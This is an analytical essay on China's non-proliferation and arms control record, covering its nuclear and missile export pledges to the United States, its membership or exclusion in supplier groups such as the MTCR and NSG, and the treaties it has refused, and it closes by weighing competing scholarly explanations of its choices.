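The sale was worth about $70,000. Under a 1994 US law, it could have cost US companies $10 billion in loan guarantees for business with China. Sanctions would have hurt American exporters as well as Beijing, and the two governments were already at odds over Chinese missile tests near Taiwan. The State Department held up new export loans for China while the two sides talked, which took about three months according to its chief negotiator.

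On 11 May 1996 China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. American officials said China had confirmed that the promise covered ring magnets. They decided against sanctions because they had no evidence that China's central government had "wilfully aided or abetted" the Pakistani programme. The CIA's director reportedly thought that Chinese officials at some level had approved the sale.

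The affair exposed a weakness in China's controls, because the Foreign Ministry said privately that it had not known about the magnets. China published its first nuclear export regulations in September 1997 and rules on goods with both civilian and nuclear uses in June 1998. These rules probably did more to change Chinese behaviour than the promise, because they specified what companies needed permission to sell.

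### Iran and the 1997 summit

The United States wanted China to limit nuclear cooperation with Iran more than the NPT required. Iran was a party to the treaty, and IAEA inspections in the 1990s had supported its claim that it was complying, so China was entitled to sell it civilian reactors under safeguards. Washington believed that Iran had a secret weapons programme, and it wanted all such cooperation to stop.

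China yielded to US pressure on nuclear exports one project at a time. China dropped the sale of a 20-megawatt research reactor in autumn 1992, just before Congress voted on attaching conditions to China's normal trade terms. In September 1995 it suspended a contract for two 300-megawatt power reactors. By November 1996 it had told American officials that it would not supply a plant to convert uranium ore into the gas that centrifuges enrich. Each time it cited technical or financial difficulties.

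Those explanations may have been partly true. Iran was turning to Russia for reactors and was reportedly unable to pay for the conversion plant. Israel, an important supplier to China's military, also opposed the sales. China had already given Iran a blueprint for the conversion plant, so the cancellation was incomplete.

The largest bargain came with Jiang's visit to Washington in October 1997. In a secret letter, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen promised that China would begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran after finishing two small projects. Medeiros notes that this promise went beyond existing international standards. In January 1998, President Clinton signed the certifications needed to put the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement into effect. China's nuclear industry could then buy American reactors, which it had wanted since the early 1980s.

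China also agreed to stop selling Iran two types of anti-ship cruise missile that the MTCR did not cover, after delivering about 150 of the 400 Iran had ordered. Jiang agreed to this over the objections of the army and the arms industry. Besides reactors, he received in return a private assurance from Clinton that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan.

The nuclear promise was tested almost at once, in January 1998, when American officials learned that a Chinese company was negotiating to sell Iran hundreds of tonnes of a chemical used in making uranium gas. The United States protested, and China stopped the sale. But early in 2001 the CIA dropped its judgement that China appeared to be keeping the promise, and in 2003 the agency's director warned that Chinese companies might be "backing away" from it.

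### What American pressure could not buy

Medeiros concludes that American policy had a significant and lasting influence on China's export behaviour, but affected missile exports much less than nuclear ones. The timing of China's concessions supports the claim that American policy mattered. China cancelled the research reactor before a vote in Congress, and made its promises of 1992, 1994 and 2000 in exchange for relief from sanctions. Without American pressure, China would probably not have given up legal nuclear sales to Iran.

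China treated nuclear and missile exports differently partly because of what its officials believed. By the 1990s they accepted that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous, but many did not think the same of missiles, which they considered ordinary weapons and often less useful than the strike aircraft the United States sold around the world. China had not helped to write the MTCR, and missiles were one of the few weapons its industry could sell competitively. China applied to join the regime in 2004 but remains outside it.

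In September 1992 President Bush, who was losing his campaign for re-election, approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, although the United States had promised in 1982 to gradually reduce its arms sales to the island. China shipped the M-11s to Pakistan two months later, and Medeiros thinks it probably did so in retaliation. But China had already sent Pakistan a training missile and launcher in 1990, so the F-16 sale more likely ended China's restraint than gave it the idea of supplying the missiles.

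From then on, Chinese negotiators argued that American weapons for Taiwan were a form of proliferation too. In 1998 the United States offered not to sell Taiwan its more advanced missile defences if China ended its missile cooperation with Iran. China wanted a ban on all missile defence cooperation with Taiwan, and the talks failed. That year China also rejected an American offer of more satellite launches and support for MTCR membership in exchange for full export controls. Satellite launches had helped win a promise in 1988, when China sold missiles mainly for money, but they mattered less to Beijing once it wanted concessions on Taiwan.

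Medeiros also links China's compliance to the general state of relations with Washington, but the dates fit this explanation less well. A member of Clinton's National Security Council staff told him that Chinese companies increased their help to Pakistan's missile programmes in late 1998. That was only months after Clinton had publicly repeated his assurances on Taiwan, and before American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. India's nuclear tests of May 1998 explain the increase better, because they gave China its own reason to strengthen Pakistan, whatever Washington offered.

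American pressure therefore worked best where China had little at stake besides money. It could stop a particular sale and get China to make its next promise more precise, but it could not make China give up a partner it wanted to arm.

### Missile fuel for Iran

Recent American accusations have concerned ingredients for missile fuel. In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a network of people and companies in Iran and China, accusing them of buying sodium perchlorate and other chemicals for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Manufacturers can turn sodium perchlorate into ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient of most solid missile fuel. The MTCR's annex lists ammonium perchlorate but not sodium perchlorate, so a supplier can avoid selling a listed chemical by selling its precursor instead.

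As early as 1996, Hong Kong authorities reportedly caught a Pakistani missile manufacturer trying to ship more than ten tonnes of ammonium perchlorate from a Chinese company, though Pakistan denied it. The 2025 sanctions, like most since 2001, targeted companies and individuals, and they are not evidence that the Chinese government approved the sales.

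## Supplier groups China joined, was refused or stayed outside

China has no vote on whether the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) should add sodium perchlorate to its annex, because China has never been a member. It belongs to only two of the five main supplier groups, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), both of which cover nuclear exports. However, it has copied much of the other three groups' control lists into its own rules.

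### Shared lists and single vetoes

Supplier groups use shared control lists because a buyer refused by one exporter can often find another. Each member applies the list through its own export licences. In the MTCR, members should never transfer the technology to produce missiles above the regime's threshold, but they decide case by case on propellants, components and materials. According to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, members also tell each other which sales they have refused, so that none of them profits from a sale another turned down. The regime cannot enforce its rules, though the United States backs it with a sanctions law.

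Because admission requires consensus, one government can block an applicant for reasons unrelated to exports. Italy vetoed India's application to the MTCR in October 2015, during a dispute over two Italian marines whom India accused of killing fishermen. India joined eight months later, after a deal with Italy. China used the same power in the NSG in 2016, when it opposed India's admission because India had not joined the NPT.

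### Joining the nuclear groups

In 1995 the United States asked China to join either the Zangger Committee or the NSG. Wolf (2004), then the State Department official in charge of non-proliferation, told Congress in *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* that China chose the committee because it was supplying a power reactor to Pakistan, at Chashma. The NSG required buyers to accept "full-scope" safeguards, meaning IAEA inspections of all their nuclear plants, and Pakistan refused. The Zangger Committee followed the NPT, which requires safeguards only on the exported items, so China could join it in 1997 and keep supplying Pakistan.

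China adopted the NSG's control lists years before it joined the group. In 1997 American negotiators asked for a Chinese list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, and the Chinese said writing one would take too long. An American official pointed out that the IAEA had already published the NSG's list in Chinese. His counterparts replied that they could not slavishly copy other countries, but the list they issued the next year matched the NSG's "right down to the indentations".

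In 2002 and 2003 Chinese officials asked how the Nuclear Suppliers Group treated contracts that a country had signed before joining. China applied on 26 January 2004 and promised to require full-scope safeguards for future sales.

Wolf defended the application before a House committee that May. He said China had ended most of its nuclear cooperation with Iran and had caused no trouble in seven years on the Zangger Committee. In the NSG, Chinese officials would regularly hear the views of more than 40 other governments. Washington also expected China to support a ban on further transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs. Wolf opposed making admission depend on better conduct over missile and chemical exports, arguing that this would bring no progress on those exports and would end China's cooperation on nuclear ones.

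Some of his colleagues disagreed. Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* reports that Under Secretary of State John Bolton and officials at the Defense Department privately opposed admission. Russia's hesitation over applications from Estonia and Lithuania also complicated the decision, because it led 21 EU countries to want all the applications discussed together. The group admitted China on 28 May.

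About three weeks earlier, China had announced that it would build a second reactor at Chashma. The NSG let new members complete earlier contracts, and the reactor would be under IAEA safeguards, so China broke no rule. But Gary Milhollin, who ran an American research group on arms control, asked what China was giving up if it could still supply Pakistan. In April 2005, Pakistani officials said that China wanted to build more reactors. The Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* judged that building them would violate the NSG's guidelines.

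China later built a third and fourth reactor at Chashma, arguing that its older agreements with Pakistan covered them. The United States disputed this, but the NSG had no way to stop the work. American objections were also weaker because in July 2005 Washington had offered civilian nuclear help to India, which, like Pakistan, refused full-scope safeguards. Wolf had assured Congress that nuclear customers would not be "an issue for China" as they were for Russia, but he was wrong about Pakistan, the customer that had kept China out of the group in the 1990s.

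### The application to the MTCR

The MTCR's Polish chairman invited China to take part, and in September 2003 Beijing answered that it was "ready to positively consider" applying, according to Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*. The two sides compared their control lists in Paris in February 2004 and discussed enforcement in Beijing in June. In July a Chinese vice foreign minister said China was willing to join. The Arms Control Association dates the application to that month, although Zaborsky wrote in October that China had not yet formally applied.

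The Missile Technology Control Regime's 34 members met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October 2004 and did not agree to admit China. Their public statement did not mention the subject. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* quotes an American official who said members doubted China would live up to the regime's standards. "They're not there yet," the official said. Ten other countries, including Romania and Kazakhstan, also failed to get in. In the weeks before the meeting, the United States had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, one of them specifically over missiles. China called the sanctions "wrong practices".

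At their next annual meeting, in Madrid in September 2005, the members did not take up China's application. American and British officials said in interviews that Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to recognise progress, but that every member thought China still had to block more sensitive exports. So American hostility alone does not explain the refusal.

Once the missile list of 2002 was in force, China's enforcement was a bigger problem than its written rules. Licensing officials defined military use narrowly, especially for buyers in countries such as Iran. China published no figures on licence refusals and relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal sales. Chinese officials admitted that customs officers at Dandong, on the North Korean border, lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles.

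Zaborsky still favoured admitting China. He argued that the MTCR had taken in countries that exported no missiles while leaving a major exporter free of its rules. He also thought membership could lead to joint space projects, which would give Washington more leverage. Sanctions had done little because most of the Chinese companies concerned did no business with Americans, but a company with a share in satellite launches would have business to lose.

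Opponents of admitting China to the MTCR feared that it would veto stricter controls, interpret existing ones as narrowly as it had interpreted its earlier pledges, and improve its missiles with secrets learned from other members or from space projects. China's conduct in the NSG supports the worry about narrow interpretation. Refusing China membership in the MTCR did more to protect the group's decision-making than to restrain China, whose exports continued.

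*The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (Bondaz, Liu and Maitre, 2021) describes what China has exported since. China has seldom sold complete ballistic missiles, and most reported sales stayed within the MTCR's limits. In 2017 Qatar paraded a Chinese missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, both just below those limits. Components are a bigger problem. Chinese companies have supplied North Korea with trucks that can carry and launch missiles, and the United States has sanctioned private dealers in China for sending gyroscopes and other parts to Iran. Bondaz and his colleagues cannot tell whether Beijing tolerates these dealers or fails to catch them.

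China's government remains on polite terms with the regime. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, credits it with a "certain positive role" and acknowledges that China borrowed its guidelines. A senior Chinese diplomat met the regime's chair in 2019. Chinese academics have become more critical. Several argued between 2006 and 2013 that stronger export controls would win China respect abroad, but others came to describe the MTCR as a tool of Western countries. NTI lists China's application as still under review.

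### Staying outside

China has adopted much of the Australia Group's system without belonging to it. In October 2002 it issued its first export controls on biological goods, with a list identical to the group's, and extended its chemical controls to cover all the equipment on the group's list. China has followed the Wassenaar Arrangement less closely. Its list of military products covers most of the same items but defines them more vaguely, which could help companies evade the controls.

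Subscribers to the Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, agree to show restraint in developing ballistic missiles, publish an annual outline of their missile policy and warn each other before launches. The Code is not a supplier group, since it controls no exports. Any state can subscribe, so China has stayed outside by choice. The Code had 143 subscribers by 2021, including the United States, Russia and India.

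China took part in drafting the Code but said in 2004 that the talks had not settled some of its concerns, which it did not name. It voted for UN resolutions supporting the Code in 2004, 2005 and 2008, then abstained on all six between 2010 and 2020. In 2020, 176 countries voted in favour and ten abstained.

In an EU-funded study, Bondaz and colleagues explain China's absence from the Code mainly by its reliance on secrecy to protect its nuclear force. Advance warning of tests would give foreign intelligence services time to watch them and draw attention to how many missiles China tests, which American officials put at 220 in 2020. China also does not want limits on its fast-growing missile force, and it worries that the Code could become another way to restrict trade in rocket technology.

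The worry about trade is the weakest of these reasons, since the Code contains no export list. The concern about secrecy is more convincing, but each state decides how much to put in its annual declaration, so China could subscribe and reveal little in it. Launch warnings would be harder to keep vague. China has accepted them only in a 2010 agreement with Russia, which covers missiles with a range above 2,000 kilometres that either country fires towards the other. Either side can withhold a warning in "exceptional cases". They renewed the agreement in 2020 for ten years.

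### The case against closed groups

China publicly objects that supplier groups let a few rich countries decide what everyone else may buy. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) develops this argument, saying that every state has the right to use technology peacefully and that developing countries should help write the rules. In response to the claim that export controls affect less than 1% of world trade, it says that the affected trade includes the most advanced equipment, which poorer countries need to catch up. It adds that most refused licence applications come from developing countries.

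The ministry quotes the groups' promises not to obstruct civilian trade and urges them to explain their decisions to outsiders, but it does not ask them to disband. It also warns against reviving CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War.

China has taken this case to the UN General Assembly since 2021, in resolutions that urge states to lift restrictions incompatible with their treaty obligations. China's 26 co-sponsors that year included Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia, according to *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) gives the vote as 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions. The resolution passed because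 abstentions do not count, but fewer than half of the participating countries supported it. The United States had voted against the draft in committee, Huang reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

The Assembly adopted a second version in 2022 and a fourth in December 2026. China's Foreign Ministry said the latest had again passed by a large vote and that nobody wanted a technological "iron curtain", according to Xinhua, which gave no vote count. The resolutions are not binding, but they let China present a dispute with Washington over advanced technology as a grievance of the developing world. Many developing countries share the complaint. The Non-Aligned Movement and the G77 have both called for an end to undue restrictions.

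### China's own controls

For years, the Chinese offices that vetted exports were in a weak position to refuse them. The state-owned missile manufacturers had the same official rank as the Ministry of Commerce, which was supposed to supervise them, and well-connected managers could sway decisions. China's first comprehensive Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. It places decisions under the government's State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and makes the Ministry of Commerce the lead licensing agency. It also covers re-exports, so the authorities can act against a dealer who buys Western components and resells them to Iran.

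The same system lets China restrict goods that other countries need. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven of these metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In October 2025, China announced controls on five more and, for the first time, on products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long applied a similar rule to semiconductors.

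China suspended the October measures for a year as part of a deal with Washington. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The seven earlier licence requirements stayed in force. That month China also extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these metals. The ban on exports to American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

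China defends such controls as an exercise of its sovereign right to protect national security, which its UN resolutions leave intact. That argument fits the ban on military users better than the broader restrictions, which Beijing has suspended in exchange for progress in trade talks. In the 1990s Washington offered to ease its export restrictions in return for Chinese promises on missiles, and Beijing can now bargain with its own controls in the same way.

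## Agreements China has refused and talks it has suspended

China turned down most of the agreements it does not belong to, although the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime kept it out of that group. Any explanation of China's record has to account for these refusals, because the treaties it joined are not enough by themselves to show why it joined. In addition to the Hague Code, China has refused to limit the size of its nuclear force, declare a halt to making material for nuclear weapons, or join the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. It has also broken off talks with the United States several times.

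### The condition for nuclear cuts

In 1982 China offered the superpowers "three stops and one reduction". As Gallagher describes it, if the superpowers stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half, China would stop the same three activities and join talks on further cuts. By 1988, Gill and Medeiros report, China had replaced the 50% figure with "drastic" or "substantial" reductions.

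The timing of this change is suspicious. The superpowers were making progress in their own arms talks and might soon have met a fixed target, but they could never be sure of meeting a demand for "drastic" cuts, because China would decide what counted. Gallagher, who is more sympathetic to China, argues that the superpowers had essentially met the 1982 terms by 1996 and that China responded by signing the test ban. But China had also offered to join talks on reductions, and it did not join them.

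China probably made the 1988 change because it wanted to keep the decision in its own hands. Its old worry that it might be unable to retaliate after an attack cannot explain the change, because its relations with both superpowers were improving at the time. That worry grew in 2002, when the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences, and this gave China a better reason to wait.

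### Three-way talks

From 2019 the Trump administration pressed China to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms control, and linked the future of two treaties to Chinese participation. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so joining would have required China to give up most of its land-based missiles. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. China refused to join either treaty. It has consistently rejected three-way reductions on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

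China still has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States or Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 China had about 600 warheads, the United States about 3,700 in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,300. But China had added roughly 100 in a year, and the US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

China argues that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. The United States replies that it and Russia have already cut theirs by more than four-fifths since their Cold War peaks, while China is expanding its own. If they cut further and China accepted no limit, they would help it catch up. China's argument also weakens as it adds warheads, since it has not said publicly how small the other arsenals would have to become.

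The United States has done little to test China's position, however. New START expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticises President Trump for making no attempt to negotiate a successor and for declining President Putin's offer to keep observing the limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that includes China. No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals, so China's condition is further from being met.

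On 19 November 2026 Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had said they would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. Giving up that many would cut the American stockpile by more than half, which is close to what China asked for in 1982. Trump's account was informal and may not describe a real offer.

The president of the NPT review conference of April and May 2026 never put the final draft forward for adoption, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), so China did not have to accept or reject it. The conference broke down mainly because the United States and Iran disagreed over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. China had made two proposals at a preparatory meeting in July 2024, neither of which would limit the size of an arsenal. It called on the five nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons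 first against each other, and it wanted a binding promise never to use them against states without nuclear weapons.

China had shown some flexibility at the previous conference, in 2022. Meier and Staack report that on the second-to-last day it dropped its objection to wording on transparency about nuclear arsenals. Russia then blocked the document for other reasons.

### Material for bombs

Gallagher says China stopped producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons in 1987. The other four recognised nuclear powers have declared moratoriums on such production, but China never has. Its existing stock was enough for the modernisation it planned in the 1990s, but not for the tenfold increase in warheads that some Chinese experts thought it might need if the United States built extensive missile defences. A moratorium would not have interfered with China's plans at the time, but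 it would have made a later build-up harder to start.

At the 2022 NPT conference, China successfully resisted calls for a moratorium. By then, a moratorium could have interfered with a build-up already under way. France, which chairs the regular consultations among the five powers, put the idea on the proposed agenda for those talks again in April 2026.

China says it would accept a treaty that bound everyone. In its 2025 white paper, it supports negotiating a verifiable ban, but only in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and with all the key countries taking part. Pakistan has blocked the negotiations there for years because it wants the treaty to cover India's existing stocks. Meier and Staack note that many observers wonder whether Beijing encourages Pakistan to do this.

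The deadlock has not always been China's fault. In 2003 China dropped its demand for parallel negotiations on weapons in space and accepted discussions instead, but the Bush administration then withdrew its support for the agreed terms of the negotiations on bomb material.

### Landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade

The Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions ban weapons that keep killing civilians after a war ends. China attends meetings of both as an observer. Since 1998 it has given training, equipment or other help with mines to more than 40 countries, according to China's State Council Information Office. It also supports the principle that countries that use cluster munitions should clear them up.

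Meier and Staack interpret this as an attempt to win standing with developing countries without giving up any weapons. They say China does not want to renounce landmines or cluster munitions while its main competitors keep them. The United States and Russia are outside both treaties. China prefers the older convention on inhumane weapons, which restricts landmines without banning them all and whose members decide by consensus.

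Beijing also objects that supporters of the two bans negotiated them outside the UN's consensus bodies. This objection cannot have been decisive, since China signed the nuclear test ban after its supporters had bypassed the talks in Geneva, where consensus was blocked.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for exports of conventional weapons, is another example. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted it by a vote in 2013, after a few countries had blocked consensus, but acceded in July 2020. The treaty does not require China's army to give up any weapons, and it lets each government judge whether a proposed sale is too risky. Joining also made China look more cooperative than the United States, because Trump had withdrawn the American signature the year before.

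### Openness on China's terms

In November 2025 China published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years (Rust, 2025, *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*). It was the first since foreign researchers found China's new missile silos in 2021. The white paper says that China keeps its nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security" and will never join an arms race. It also says that China is improving its early warning, response speed and missiles' ability to get past defences.

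The white paper does not state how many warheads China has or how many it considers the minimum. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) finds that the white paper only partly explains the build-up, and Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) notes that China accepts no restrictions on specific weapons systems in it. Rust thinks China was never likely to disclose details of its arsenal.

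China argues that being open about its intentions matters more than disclosing how many weapons it has, and offers its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. That promise would be valuable if other countries could rely on it, but they cannot verify it, and a government can abandon such a promise in a crisis. China does sometimes disclose more, as in September 2024, when it warned several countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific.

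The Obama administration ran into the same disagreement. American officials suggested that China reveal the exact number of its current and planned weapons in the opening round of official nuclear talks, and China objected strongly. Chinese officials wanted the United States to begin by acknowledging that each country could destroy the other. Gallagher reports that the administration seriously considered doing so but feared that China would give nothing in return. The administration also wanted officers from China's missile force to attend, and in March 2011 it decided not to take part in talks led by the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

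### Suspended talks

China and the United States held a meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Both countries had used such breaks before:

| Year | What stopped | Who stopped it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Military contacts | United States | Tiananmen killings |
| 1995 | Military contacts | China | Speech by Taiwan's president at an American university |
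| 1998–1999 | China's reports to the UN arms register | China | The United States listed its arms exports to Taiwan |
| 1999 | Military contacts | China | American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade |
| 2022 | Several military dialogues | China | Visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives |
| 2024 | Nuclear arms control talks | China | American arms sales to Taiwan |

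Four of China's five suspensions concerned Taiwan, and none was a response to something the Americans had done in the talks. Suspending talks lets China protest while giving up little, especially as the United States usually wants information about Chinese forces more than China wants to discuss them. China has been much more careful about leaving treaties. Gallagher notes that it left none of its arms control agreements in response to the Bush administration's policies, although it objected strongly to many of those policies.

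Some contacts have resumed, and China reports to the UN arms register again. Officials from the five nuclear powers met in New York in October 2026 to discuss their nuclear policies, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). These consultations began in 2010 and continued while the talks with Washington were suspended. China coordinated them from August 2024 to August 2025. American officials said in September 2026 that they had been quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal and the accusation that it carried out a secret nuclear test. CNN reported that China had proposed that the two countries visit each other's weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied it.

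On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no timetable or limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This omission is weak evidence of a new policy, since the white paper had repeated the demand only a year earlier.

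### What the refusals have in common

China's objection to nuclear limits cannot be only about the number of warheads, because a ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, as in New START, would have let it more than double its arsenal. China would have had serious grounds for complaint only if its ceiling were lower than the American one, which would have made its inferiority permanent.

Openness is probably the bigger obstacle. New START required inspections and data exchanges, while China relies on secrecy to protect its nuclear force. China has accepted hundreds of chemical weapons inspections, but it says it has no chemical weapons left. Its need for nuclear secrecy should shrink as its nuclear force becomes harder to destroy.

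The landmine and cluster munition bans apply the same rules to every member and do not require countries to reveal secrets about their nuclear forces. The obstacle for China is that its rivals have not joined. Meier and Staack say China will not accept limits on its weapons unless the United States accepts similar ones. The treaties China has joined fit this pattern. It signed the test ban just after the United States did, and the two countries ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day.

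China does propose binding limits in areas where it is behind. In 2008, China and Russia presented a draft treaty against placing weapons in space. The draft would have banned American missile defences in orbit but not the ground-launched anti-satellite weapon that China had tested the year before.

Yet China does not always refuse an agreement when it is behind. It signed the nuclear test ban under pressure from developing countries, although the treaty preserved a large American lead in test data. It has faced less pressure over the size of its arsenal, probably because the American and Russian arsenals are still much larger.

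## Which explanation fits the record

Pressure from developing countries is only one explanation scholars have offered for China's choices. Most of these scholars studied one kind of agreement, such as arms treaties, export pledges or environmental funds, and emphasised the cause easiest to see there. Hameiri and Zeng, in *State Transformation and China's Engagement in Global Governance*, think the wider debate about China's intentions has reached an impasse because there is evidence both that China wants to overturn existing rules and that it accepts them. Comparing different kinds of agreement, including those China refused, can at least rule out some simpler explanations.

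### What each explanation predicts

A government that adapts keeps its aims but changes its tactics when its incentives change. If China adapts, it should join an agreement once joining requires little sacrifice or staying out does it serious harm, and refuse any limit that would interfere with its plans. A government learns when its officials' beliefs change, for instance when they come to believe that the spread of nuclear weapons endangers their own country. If China has learned, it should keep its commitments after outside pressure fades and find the next agreement easier to accept.

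The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston contrasted these two ideas in a 1996 article, *Learning versus Adaptation*, which Gill and Medeiros list among the few works on how China makes arms control decisions. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, published the same year, he treated China's preferences on arms control as relatively fixed and American decisions as more likely to change, a view closer to adaptation than to learning.

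Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, gave more weight to contact with foreign diplomats, which he said can change a government's conduct in three ways. Newcomers may copy other members, change their minds, or cooperate to gain standing and avoid disapproval. He calls the third social influence. He concluded that taking part in more security institutions led Chinese officials to accept more limits on their country. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, Olson's (2012) review of the book, says Johnston was mainly interested in cooperation that needed neither side payments nor threats. If social influence matters, China should sometimes accept a real disadvantage to avoid standing alone, especially in front of countries whose respect it wants.

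If Medeiros is right about American leverage, China should make concessions when Washington offers or threatens something, and cooperate less when American policy damages its security. He found that China did cooperate less in response to American missile defence.

Kastner, Pearson and Rector focus on bargaining power, asking what a rising power could obtain without a regime (its outside options) and whether the regime could work without that power. A country with poor outside options should invest in the regime. One with good outside options should free-ride if the regime can work without it, and otherwise threaten to withhold support unless it gets concessions. The Graduate Institute Library's *E-book of the Week* (2020) adds that the established powers' outside options matter too. Kastner, Pearson and Rector applied the argument to North Korea's nuclear programme and financial regulation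 in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (2016), then extended it to non-proliferation and climate in *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018). They say China accepted the non-proliferation regime, and moved from holding up agreement on climate to investing in it.

Weiss and Wallace (2021), in *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, explain China's response to international rules by how central an issue is to the Communist Party's hold on power and how much domestic interests differ over it. On their account, China should resist foreign rules most strongly where they threaten the party's rule. Where ministries and industries disagree, its position should depend on which of them prevails, and it may carry out its promises unevenly. This account explains China's resistance to condemnation over human rights, which social influence explains badly. Olson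 notes that Johnston counted that resistance as a possible counter-example to his social influence theory.

### The cases compared

The table includes four refusals. Its penalty column covers sanctions, trade restrictions and lost aid, but not diplomatic disapproval.

| Case | Limit on what China had or was doing | Material reward | Penalty for staying out | Support among developing countries | Special or lighter status | Outcome |
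|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes: the tests it was about to begin | No | No | Wide | No | Refused |
| Ozone, 1987 terms | Yes: CFCs and halons | Promised, but no fund | Yes: trade ban | Partial | Yes: ten more years | Refused |
| Ozone, 1990 terms | Yes: CFCs and halons | Yes: Multilateral Fund | Yes: trade ban | Growing | Yes: ten more years | Joined 1991 |
| NPT | Only nuclear exports | Indirect: better relations with Japan, its main donor | No | Wide | Yes: nuclear-weapon state | Joined 1992 |
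| Climate convention and Kyoto Protocol | No | Promised aid; later, carbon credits | No | Wide | Yes: no emission limit | Joined 1993 and 2002 |
| Missile export pledges | Yes: exports | Yes: satellite launches, sanctions relief | Yes: US sanctions | Little | No | Promised, interpreted narrowly |
| Nuclear test ban | Yes: tests | No | Indirect: Japan froze grants over testing | Wide | No | Signed 1996, not ratified |
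| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes: former weapons plants, industrial secrecy | Yes: Japan pays for its abandoned shells | Small: chemical trade | Wide | No | Ratified 1997 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Yes: landmines | No | No | Wide | No | Refused |
| Paris Agreement | Only through its own targets | Little | No | Wide | Yes: softer duties | Joined 2016 |
| Nuclear force limits | Yes: its build-up | No | No | Little pressure on China | No | Refused |

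None of these conditions is present in every agreement China joined. Support among developing countries comes closest, because only the missile pledges, which China made to Washington alone, lacked it. But China refused the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Mine Ban Treaty, which also had wide support. None of the four agreements China refused offered a material reward it could count on. But China did not always need such a reward to join, since it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty without one and got little for joining the Paris Agreement.

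The test ban is therefore the hardest case to explain. It limited China's weapons, brought China no money and gave it no special status. The Mine Ban Treaty has the same features, but China stayed out of it.

Two conditions not in the table help separate the weapons treaties China signed from those it did not: whether the United States accepted the same limit, and whether China had finished the weapons work it considered essential. Both were true of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. It joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but China had not yet exploded its first bomb. Washington and Moscow limited their long-range nuclear forces until February 2026, but China was still building its own.

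China has accepted a significant limit on its own weapons only when its main rival did the same and its own programme could bear it. This fits adaptation well, but it rests on five cases, and it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the results. It is also hard to judge when a programme is finished, because outsiders usually learn what China considered essential only after it stops.

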